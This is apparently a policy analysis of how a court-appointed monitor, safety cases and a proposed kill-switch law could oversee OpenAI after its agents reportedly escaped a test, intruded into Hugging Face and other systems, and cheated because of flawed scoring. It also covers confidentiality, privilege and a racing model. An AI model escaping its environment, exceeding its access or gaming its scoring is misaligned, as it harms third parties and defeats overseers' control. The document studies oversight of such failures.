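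FirstEnergy installed a replacement lid in 2002, but the reactor stayed shut for more than a year afterwards. The NRC also wanted to know why staff had let acid deposits build up for years and whether managers now put safety ahead of production. NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2004* lists a meeting on 12 February 2004 where the company made its case for restarting. Two weeks later the panel, which had assembled the evidence, recommended approval to the NRC's regional administrator. The NRC (2004) closed every commitment in the 2002 letter before an official senior to the panel approved the restart on 8 March.

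Supervision continued after the restart. The NRC kept inspectors at the plant around the clock during startup and stationed three there permanently, one more than usual. *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, by panel chairman Grobe, had also called for five years of annual independent assessments of operations, engineering, safety culture and how the plant corrected its own problems. The NRC ordered them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC reviewed 20 assessments between 2004 and 2009, checked the assessors' credentials and carried out its own inspections.

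The NRC had good reason not to rely on the company's word. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that employees had made false statements to the agency before the cavity was found. In 2010 an inspection found new cracks in the replacement lid's nozzles before they had caused comparable damage. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from a single plant how much the panel or the assessments contributed.

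By contrast, OpenAI decided for itself when to resume its largest training run in August, and an agent in a training run escaped onto the internet 23 days later. An outside panel would have made OpenAI prove that its repairs were in place, although it might have missed the DNS flaw too. Regulators can also give too much weight to a company's costs, as the NRC's hesitation in 2001 shows. Approval for a training run would have to expire sooner than approval for a reactor, because training keeps changing the model.

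### Safety cases as a condition of resuming training

A safety case could serve as the checklist for restarting a training run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, treat safety cases as arguments about deployment. A safety case for training would need regular updates, because the model may gain abilities that the original case did not cover. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, saw a role for safety cases in both government regulation and company policy, but thought more work was needed before safety cases could substantially inform decisions.

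OpenAI proposed something similar on 28 September 2026, eight days after the DNS escape. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases are only an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

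*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes a proposed process in which a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If someone discovers a flaw that might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

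Only OpenAI executives hold vetoes, and they have a stake in keeping the run on schedule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advanced to the next stage, but the oversight it described was still internal. By 1 December, OpenAI was proposing that developers prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability, but it did not specify how to enforce this.

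A court order could fill that gap by requiring that the monitor receive the safety case and the dissent report before each restart. The dissent report may be more useful than the safety case, because its author knows the systems and is tasked with finding fault. If the monitor found that a restart condition had failed, OpenAI would need the judge's permission to continue.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

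The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) relays concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. But Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, before either company announced the attack.

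The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. When writing the detailed rules, the department would consider a graded response. A developer might first slow a model or limit its computing power, then disable a particular capability, suspend the model, and finally shut it down. It could also move services that depend on the model to an earlier version. Steps short of a full stop are common in other industries. For example, the aviation regulator capped Boeing's production in 2024.

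The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that a serious incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify this, by inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the department considered the request. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

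The emergency power is narrower than the sponsors suggest. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the draft requires that an incident has already happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The law would also cover only companies that offer the system to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and used an unreleased model. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's servers. It would have more trouble applying the law to the research model, which OpenAI never offered to anyone.

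Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately in an emergency. He also warned that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. He may be right about how quickly the government could issue an order. But the duty to maintain a shutdown capability would still help, because the company's own staff could use it without waiting for the government. His second concern is a reason to update the rules often, and the bill would require yearly updates.

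The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors, only two of them Republicans. Lieu, whom House Democrats have just elected as their caucus chair, wants it passed before this Congress ends but will probably have to reintroduce it in January.

### How a monitorship ends

A monitorship can end on a fixed date or when the monitor certifies that the repairs are complete. A fixed date limits the cost, but a reluctant company can wait for that date to pass. Certification gives the company a reason to finish sooner, but a monitor who charges by the hour has a reason to keep finding faults.

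An order can combine the two by setting a two-year term that ends early if the monitor certifies the repairs and the judge agrees. The judge could extend the term for cause, such as a failed recheck, withheld records or another escape with the same cause. Repeated extensions can add years, as they did after American prosecutors made a two-year agreement with the bank Standard Chartered in 2012 over sanctions violations. The last extension ran until April 2021. An order should therefore limit the length of each extension and name the repair the company must complete.

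Before certification, the monitor should see the repairs work through at least one complete frontier training run, including unannounced drills. Several months without an incident should not be enough, since the company may have run few risky tests in that time. After certification, supervision could taper off, as it did at Davis-Besse, with yearly outside assessments after the monitor leaves. The order should apply to OpenAI's testing and training in general, because the company could retire the models involved in the attack well before the two years are up.

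## Trade secrets, security and confidentiality

A developer that refuses to hand over material will usually say that it is a trade secret, that releasing it would be dangerous, that it contains private data, or that it is legally privileged. These can be good reasons to keep the material from the public, but they are much weaker reasons to keep it from a monitor who has promised confidentiality.

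| Reason | Harm from disclosure | Keep it from the monitor? | Keep it from the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Rivals copy methods that the developer paid to create | Rarely | Yes, if secrecy has real commercial value |
| Security | Thieves run the model without safeguards, or attackers use an unrepaired flaw | Copies of the weights only | Weights always; flaws until the repair is in place |
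| Users' privacy | Strangers learn people's secrets or passwords | Identifying details, unless a question depends on them | Yes, apart from totals |
| Legal privilege | Opponents in court get the company's legal advice | The advice, but not the facts | Yes, unless the company gives up the privilege |

### Trade secrets

California and federal law define a trade secret in similar ways. The information must have economic value because others do not know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. An AI developer's training methods and scoring systems could qualify, and so could its knowledge of what failed. If OpenAI worked out which kind of scoring had led its agents to cheat, a rival could use the answer to avoid an expensive mistake. The fact that managers missed a warning has no such value, because disclosing it would embarrass OpenAI without helping anyone build a model.

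Trade secret law requires only reasonable secrecy, so companies keep their protection when they share secrets with employees, suppliers and possible buyers who promise confidentiality. The same applies to sharing them with a monitor, and OpenAI could sue a monitor who leaked. California's Evidence Code lets a company refuse to reveal a trade secret in court unless the refusal would conceal fraud or cause injustice. Judges often order disclosure under restrictions instead.

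The leading case on secrets that a company gives to the government is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency before it could sell its pesticides. The US Supreme Court held that trade secrets in the data could be property, so the government might owe compensation for revealing them or using them to assess a competitor's product.

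Monsanto's right to compensation depended on what the law guaranteed when the company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company had marked as trade secrets, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency broke that guarantee. It had no claim over earlier data, because the law had not explicitly guaranteed confidentiality, or over later data, because by then the law specified how the agency could use and disclose what companies submitted. An order appointing a monitor should therefore state at the start what the monitor may publish. A vague promise to keep everything confidential could later give OpenAI a claim for compensation, or at least an argument against publication.

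### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

Elon Musk's company xAI is using the constitutional protection for property to fight a fairly mild disclosure requirement. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

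In early March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he let xAI pursue its claim but found its property argument too abstract. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that he decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional.

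xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's position and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

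xAI's claim that the law threatens its business is harder to believe when its rivals have complied. Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. Even if xAI wins, the ruling may not help a developer that wants to keep secrets from a monitor, because AB 2013 requires publication to everyone. But Bernal's objection would apply to such a developer too. A company that claims a trade secret should have to identify it.

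### Security and privacy

Anyone who stole the weights of OpenAI's research model could run it with no safeguards, and OpenAI would have no way to recover the weights. A monitor almost never needs a copy because it can test the model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore reasonably refuse to hand over the weights. It would need a better reason to stop a monitor from running the model at all, which is what it did with METR.

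Details of a security flaw are usually dangerous only until someone fixes it. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, which other companies also use, and publishing that flaw before the software's maker had fixed it would have put those companies at risk. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a monitor could do the same. The monitor itself needs the details immediately, because it cannot test a fix without knowing what was broken.

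Privacy matters even when the records come from tests. The July transcripts could contain Hugging Face users' credentials, and California's complaint lists foreign health databases among the agents' targets. A monitor can often work with copies in which the company has replaced names and passwords with codes. The company should use the same code for the same person in every transcript so that the monitor can follow events across them. The monitor should also compare a random sample with the originals to check that the company has not removed too much.

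OpenAI has had to prepare data in this way before. In January 2026, a federal judge in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. Europeans' data is harder to share, because under EU privacy law an American court's order is not enough by itself to justify sending personal data abroad.

### Ways to let a monitor see secrets

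Courts and companies have developed several ways to show secrets to outsiders safely. Each makes the monitor's work slower or less complete.

| Protection | Likely cost in speed | Likely cost in completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality undertaking | A day or two for each person | Outside experts cannot help until they sign |
| Bar on working for rivals | Several weeks of extra recruiting | Some well-qualified people refuse the job |
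| Inspection room | Travel, and access only at set hours | Reviewers cannot use all their own tools |
| Source-code protocol | Days of waiting for printouts | Limits on copying make long programs hard to analyse |
| Secure computing | A wait for approval of each program | The monitor finds only what it thought to search for |
| Public and sealed reports | Weeks of argument over redactions | None for the judge, but gaps for the public |

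A confidentiality undertaking is a signed promise not to reveal or misuse what the monitor learns. It is the cheapest protection and often the only one needed for internal messages. The undertaking should not stop the monitor from reporting to the judge or warning people in danger.

A reviewer who has studied OpenAI's training code for a year could help a competitor without copying any of it. A temporary bar on working for rivals addresses this risk. But California generally voids contracts that stop people from practising their profession, so a bar in a reviewer's contract might not hold up. The judge could instead put the bar in the appointment order, covering only similar work and lasting one year.

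The federal court for northern California publishes a model order for lawsuits involving valuable source code. Under the order, the owner puts the code on a computer without internet access in a secured room. The other side's experts can read the code and ask for limited printouts, but cannot copy it onto their own devices. The owner may watch them only to prevent unauthorised copying or recording. This limit would matter for a monitor, because OpenAI could otherwise learn which parts of its system the monitor suspected and prepare its answers.

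The New York Times case also shows the risk of inspecting a company's data on its own machines. OpenAI let experts for the newspaper and another publisher search its training data on computers that OpenAI controlled. By November 2024, the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. That month, the publishers' lawyers told the court that OpenAI engineers had erased some of the experts' saved results. The lawyers did not think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change the publishers had requested. A monitor should keep its notes and results where the company can't alter them.

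Secure computing lets a monitor analyse data without seeing it. The monitor writes a program, such as one that counts the training runs in which an agent contacted an outside address. The program runs where the data is stored, and the monitor receives only the count. Some processors can isolate the program and produce a signed record of which code ran, so neither side has to trust the other's account of what ran.

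Secure computing works well for counting known events but poorly for exploring, because an investigator often learns what to ask next by reading something odd and rarely sees anything unexpected in a count. Approval also takes time. If OpenAI had two working days to check each result and the monitor needed 20 results in sequence, the checks alone could take eight weeks. The order could exempt simple totals from approval and require checks only for results that include text. Secure computing also can't reveal whether the company left out records, so the monitor would still need the same completeness checks as for ordinary logs.

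### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. A related rule protects work that lawyers and their helpers prepare for a lawsuit. Neither covers the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). An engineer who told OpenAI's lawyers why the ExploitGym run continued after 27 June would still have to tell a monitor who had the power to ask.

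A company cannot make an ordinary report privileged by having its lawyers commission it. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the bank to give the report to customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. OpenAI could face the same argument over CrowdStrike's work. The outcome would depend on why OpenAI hired the firm and who used the results.

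A company may be willing to share privileged findings with a monitor but fear that opponents in court will then obtain them. Showing a privileged document to an outsider usually waives the privilege against everyone else too. If OpenAI gave the monitor its lawyers' analysis of the missed warnings, any organisation suing over an intrusion could demand the same analysis. In *McKesson v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeals court held that a company had lost its privilege over an internal investigation by giving the results to federal authorities, even though the authorities had signed confidentiality agreements.

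One possible solution is an agreement that lets a company share privileged documents with its monitor while preserving the privilege. Siemens, the German engineering company, had such a provision in its plea agreement when it pleaded guilty in a foreign bribery case in 2008 and accepted a monitor. The agreement binds only those who sign it, however, so a plaintiff who did not sign can still argue that the privilege was waived. After *McKesson*, OpenAI would take a real risk if it relied on such an agreement in California.

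A federal judge can remove much of that risk by ordering, under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, that sharing documents in connection with a case does not waive the privilege. The order binds other federal and state courts. A state judge in San Francisco has no equivalent power over courts elsewhere. California law preserves the privilege if the holder was coerced into disclosing the material, and in 2008 an appeals court applied that rule to energy companies that had given documents to federal investigators under pressure. OpenAI would have trouble making the same argument about documents it agreed to share in a settlement.

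Legislators could let a developer share privileged material with a monitor without losing the privilege against anyone else, as federal law already lets banks do with their regulators. Until they do, the safest course is for OpenAI to give the monitor a separate factual account, with the original logs and messages, and withhold its lawyers' opinions. The monitor would not get a candid assessment from people who know the company well, but it could still make its own assessment.

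### Whether the public can see a monitor's report

The HSBC and Siemens monitorships both led to lawsuits over publication of the monitors' reports. HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 under a deferred prosecution agreement over money laundering and sanctions violations. John Gleeson, the trial judge, ordered prosecutors to file the HSBC monitor's report with the court. A member of the public who had a complaint against the bank asked to see it, and in January 2016 Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version.

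*United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, reversed that order. The public has a presumptive right to see documents that are relevant to a judge's work. The report was not relevant to Gleeson's work because he had no authority to supervise the agreement. It might have become relevant if prosecutors had revived the charges, but the appeals court would not order its release based on that possibility.

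The same opinion distinguishes two earlier cases in which the public had a right of access to reports because judges helped enforce the underlying agreements. In one, a court officer investigated union corruption under a consent decree and filed a progress report. In the other, consultants reported to a judge on whether a county was improving its jails under a settlement. If California wants the public to see a monitor's findings about OpenAI, it should therefore insist on a settlement that a court can enforce.

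The Second Circuit noted that the public could still ask for the HSBC report under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives access to federal agencies' records, subject to nine exemptions. The news organisation 100Reporters had already asked under the act for records of the Siemens monitorship. The monitor, Theo Waigel, had written four annual reports of several hundred pages each, and the Justice Department was withholding more than 4,000 pages in full.

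In *100Reporters LLC v. United States Department of Justice* (2017), Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the reports contained confidential commercial information. He reasoned that publishing them would give competitors a free guide to a compliance system that Siemens had paid to build, as well as details of its customers and acquisitions. But he did not accept embarrassment as a valid reason for secrecy, and he did not see how a competitor would benefit from the names of employees whom Waigel had planned to interview. He asked to see samples of other documents before ruling on them.

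In a second ruling in 2018, Contreras let the department withhold the annual reports on the separate ground that releasing them could make its internal discussions less frank, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the decision, *100Reporters LLC v. DOJ* (2018). But he ordered the release of some other material. *DOJ Required to Produce to Media Organization Certain Information* (2018), an alert from the law firm Weil, says companies had until then been able to presume that what they gave a monitor would stay confidential. In 2019 the US Supreme Court made it easier to keep company information secret. Under *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, companies no longer have to show substantial competitive harm if they normally keep the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

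The HSBC report is still secret more than a decade after the monitor wrote it. The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed requested it in 2019, but in *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), Judge Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the department withhold every page. He had read Gleeson's redacted version privately and thought that a few more redactions would stop criminals from exploiting the weaknesses the report described. He also agreed that some of the withheld passages were "mundane". But foreign regulators had helped the monitor on the understanding that the whole report would stay confidential, and Britain's financial regulator said under oath that it might refuse to share information in future if any of it came out.

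Contreras's ruling shows how much an early promise of secrecy can keep from the public. The monitor at OpenAI might also need help from foreign governments whose systems the agents entered. The order should make clear to those governments from the outset that the monitor will publish a redacted report, and should let them mark what they want to keep secret.

Regular public summaries can make up for some of the secrecy. While the HSBC report stayed sealed, prosecutors filed public letters every quarter about the bank's progress. In a letter of April 2015, they reported the monitor's finding that senior managers had resisted criticism from internal auditors, and that one audit report had become more favourable as a result. The letter disclosed this serious problem without revealing the bank's systems or its customers' data.

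The federal Freedom of Information Act does not apply to California's Attorney General or courts. The state's own public records law exempts the Attorney General's investigative files, so the public would have a better chance of seeing a monitor's report if the monitor filed it in court. A California judge can normally seal a court record only after finding that an overriding interest outweighs public access and that the sealing is no broader than necessary. A request to seal a whole report would probably fail if redactions could protect that interest.

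### The European confidentiality rule

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. This duty covers the independent experts who may evaluate a model for the Commission. Authorities can ask only for data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and exercise their powers. They must protect it against cyberattack and delete it when they no longer need it.

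The article assumes that officials will see trade secrets, so a developer cannot cite trade secrecy as a general reason to refuse them access. It does little to help the public, because it does not require a public version of an evaluation. The duty to delete data could also make an expert's conclusions harder to check later. The Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it, but a monitor appointed by a San Francisco judge is not obviously one of them, so California may not get European findings about OpenAI's agents.

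### Deciding a disputed refusal

Neither OpenAI nor the monitor should have the final say on a refusal, because both have an interest in the answer. The judge could appoint a referee to rule within a week, and either side could then appeal to the judge. If a settlement didn't involve a court, the parties would have to name someone neutral in advance.

OpenAI should have to describe the item, identify the harm and explain why none of the usual protections would prevent that harm. An employee who knows the material should sign the explanation. *Leopold* set a similar standard for the Justice Department, which had to justify withholding each portion of the report and could not rely on speculative fears. The referee would then ask whether the monitor needs the item to answer a question in its mandate, and whether the harm would still occur if only the monitor saw the item. Whether to publish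 the item is a separate decision that can wait until the monitor has finished.

The referee would normally read the disputed item in private. California judges can do this for trade secrets, but the Evidence Code generally prevents them from ordering a company to show them its legal advice to decide whether it is privileged. For legal advice, OpenAI would have to supply the date, author, recipients and purpose of each document, and the referee would rule based on those details.

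The passages of agents' reasoning that OpenAI kept out of METR's public report, citing intellectual property, would be a good test case for a referee. METR had already seen them, so only publication was at issue. A competitor could train its own model on a large collection of another model's reasoning, but several dozen short passages would be of little use. A few might mention an internal tool or a training method. A referee would probably remove those details and release the rest, unless OpenAI gave a more specific reason to withhold it.

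When the referee upholds a refusal, the monitor's public report should include the entry from its log of refusals, worded so that it does not reveal the secret. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo already rules out withholding information because it is unfavourable, and a court order should do the same. The report should also label each redaction with its reason and give the number of redactions made for each reason. If OpenAI claimed privilege over 200 documents and trade secrets in only five, the judge might want to know why so much of its safety work had gone through lawyers.

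## How competition affects monitoring

A monitored developer gives up some time, staff attention and secrecy while its rivals carry on as before. If those rivals are less careful, slowing one company could make AI development overall more dangerous. Which developers a monitorship should cover therefore depends partly on how large these effects are.

### What a month's delay costs

Most monitoring does not require a developer to stop work, since a monitor can read logs while a training run continues. The main burden is then staff time, which is small in total but falls on a few people. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus, puts the company's headcount at about 5,300. A monitor that kept 20 engineers busy full time would occupy less than 0.4 per cent of its staff, but those 20 might be the only people who understood the test environment well enough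 to repair it.

A hold on a training run or release puts a developer at a greater competitive disadvantage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a capabilities index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A 30-day hold would take up about 60 per cent of a median stay, assuming that the model would have taken the lead on its original release date and that rivals kept to their schedules.

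The loss from a month's delay looks smaller when measured in capability. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. That is less than Epoch's margin of error for a leading model, which is about 3 points either way. But when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, it led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points. A company could therefore lose first place by delaying a month, without most users noticing a difference.

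Progress may also have sped up since Epoch calculated that trend. Globaia, a website that charts the index, lists a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Fable 5 had scored about 162.5 five months earlier. That is a gain of a little over 2 points a month, though the comparison is rough because Epoch revises old scores as it adds new tests.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a short interruption need not be ruinous. It paused training twice in 2026, yet *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists OpenAI's latest model as one of the two at the top of Epoch's index in November. OpenAI might have been further ahead without the pauses.

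None of these figures measures lost revenue. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's sales in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. New models matter to sales, but many customers would keep paying for existing models if a hold delayed the next release by a month. The figures also leave out the harm that a hold might prevent. Much of the benefit of preventing that harm would go to companies like Hugging Face, so a developer deciding for itself has reason to undervalue it.

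### The racing argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of the worry that competition erodes safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

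A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *es*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the races the team would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/*n* with *n* teams. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

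*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If there were two teams but they were half as hostile to each other, both would choose complete safety.

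The original model has no monitor, but it is easy to add one that forces a team to take full precautions. The table applies the same rules to two teams that do not know their capabilities, again with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1. The safety levels in the last two rows are assumptions, not equilibria.

| Situation | First team's safety | Rival's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
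| Monitor at the first team; the rival does not react | 1 | 0.5 | 44% |
| Monitor at the first team; the rival chooses its best response | 1 | 0.82 | 12% |
| Careful team and careless rival, no monitor | 0.7 | 0.3 | 63% |
| Monitor at the careful team; the rival does not react | 1 | 0.3 | 67% |

In the third row, monitoring one team makes its rival safer too. The rival now wins two-thirds of the time, so it gains less from skipping precautions and has more to lose from a disaster. The racing objection holds in the last row, where the monitor slows the more careful team and the less careful one doesn't change its behavior. Whether to monitor a single developer therefore depends partly on how its precautions compare with its rivals'. The attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to argue that OpenAI was the more careful team.

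In the model, if the two teams in the first row learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 per cent. A monitor should therefore avoid publishing how close a developer is to its next advance. Information about safety could instead reduce the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than they would at equilibrium, and a monitor could reassure each team that the other was keeping its promise.

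Armstrong and colleagues model a single race with one winner. In practice, a company that loses first place in AI can regain it within weeks, so it has less reason to risk everything on its next system. Armstrong and colleagues made their practical conclusions conditional on the results holding in more realistic models.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers' own rules take competition into account. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

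Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, that commitment no longer applies when the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

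These conditions are partly reasonable, because a pause by one company does little good if a less careful one takes its place. But they make a pause unlikely when leads are short. Fable 5's 0.8-point lead in June equaled about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Anthropic's unreleased models may have been further ahead, but outsiders could not check that.

A court order should not contain a condition that lets the company relax requirements because of a rival's conduct. If a rival's conduct made a requirement pointless, the company could present evidence and ask the judge to change it. The company should also have to tell the monitor whenever it relaxed its own rules because of a rival's behaviour. OpenAI has added safety cases since 2025, so the monitor would need to use whichever version of the company's rules was in force.

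### Whether a monitor at one company is fair

OpenAI has objected to California's and Florida's attempts to restrict it, arguing that other developers have the same problem. After Florida asked for its injunction in September, the company called for policies covering "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has said that innovation must follow the law "no matter the product or the company", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

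A court imposes a remedy because the defendant broke the law, and a rival's similar conduct does not change that. In *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958), a car parts maker wanted to delay an order against its pricing until its competitors were under the same restriction. The US Supreme Court left that decision to the Federal Trade Commission, even though the company said it would lose business in the meantime.

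This answer assumes a proven violation, which California does not yet have. Until it does, OpenAI can fairly ask why the state chose it first. The scale of the Hugging Face attack is a good reason, but it would not justify ignoring other developers if they had similar failures. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, of which OpenAI had published six in September.

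| Coverage | What brings a company in | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | A proven violation or a settlement | The order can fit a known failure | Rivals with the same fault carry on |
| Every company with a similar incident | A common definition of a serious incident | Similar failures get similar treatment | Companies gain by not finding incidents |
| The whole industry | The size of the company or the capability of its models | Nobody can escape by staying quiet | It needs new laws and many more qualified monitors |

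Monitoring the whole industry is the best long-term answer to the racing problem, because no developer would then gain an advantage from being unmonitored. But waiting for Congress to require it would leave the known failures at OpenAI without an outside check, possibly for years. California could start with OpenAI and apply the same definition of an incident to other companies, which would make the decision to start with OpenAI easier to defend. The nonprofits' suit against several developers might widen coverage sooner, if the court finds that the nonprofits have standing.

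A full monitorship at every developer would also be wasteful. A developer that has never had a serious incident could have regular audits, and get a monitor only if an audit or incident revealed a serious failure.

### The incentive to disclose

If being honest about an incident leads to a monitor, a company has less reason to be honest or to look for incidents. OpenAI's own statements have already been used against it. California's count of more than 80 losses of control came from the company's own reports, according to IBTimes UK. Florida quoted safety warnings by OpenAI's chief executive, its chief scientist and a board member in its motion, according to Tom's Hardware.

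So far, legal pressure has not stopped OpenAI from disclosing failures. It published its six September reports after states had begun demanding answers, and disclosed more failures in October. It may have feared that someone else would reveal the failures, since it had notified many of the affected organisations.

A rough calculation shows what it would take to make disclosure the cheaper choice. Suppose a monitor would cost the company $50 million in fees, staff time and delay, and a hidden incident has a 20 per cent chance of coming out. With no extra penalty, hiding it costs $10 million on average. A penalty for concealment would have to reach $200 million before hiding cost as much as disclosing:

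0.2 × ($50 million + $200 million) = $50 million.

If self-reporting halved the cost of the monitorship, a penalty of $75 million would be enough. If the chance of discovery rose to 50 per cent, a penalty of $50 million would be enough even without the discount for self-reporting. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which a large developer could easily afford.

American aviation has long given credit for self-reporting. A pilot who reports an accidental rule violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots, controllers and others file many thousands of reports a year, which suggests that people will admit mistakes if the consequences are limited. NASA also removes the reporter's identity before sharing a report, but an AI developer can't stay anonymous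 so easily when only a few companies run such tests.

The credit should lower the fine or shorten the monitorship. It should not cancel the monitor automatically, as it can under the Justice Department's 2026 policy, because an AI developer's repairs may be hard to verify. A company might still avoid a full monitorship if it could prove to an independent tester that its repair worked.

Penalties for concealment apply only to what a company knows and hides, so a company that never searches its logs has nothing to conceal. Mandatory reporting has the same weakness unless the law also requires a search. A useful rule would require developers to keep their logs, search them in a set way and report how much they searched. Regulators could then compare the number of incidents with the amount of material searched, so a company that searched more would not automatically seem more dangerous.

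The decision to appoint a monitor could then depend on how serious the failure was and whether the repair worked, rather than being triggered by the company's report. Concealing the failure could count heavily against the company.

### Antitrust law and joint restraint

Developers could solve part of the racing problem by agreeing to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

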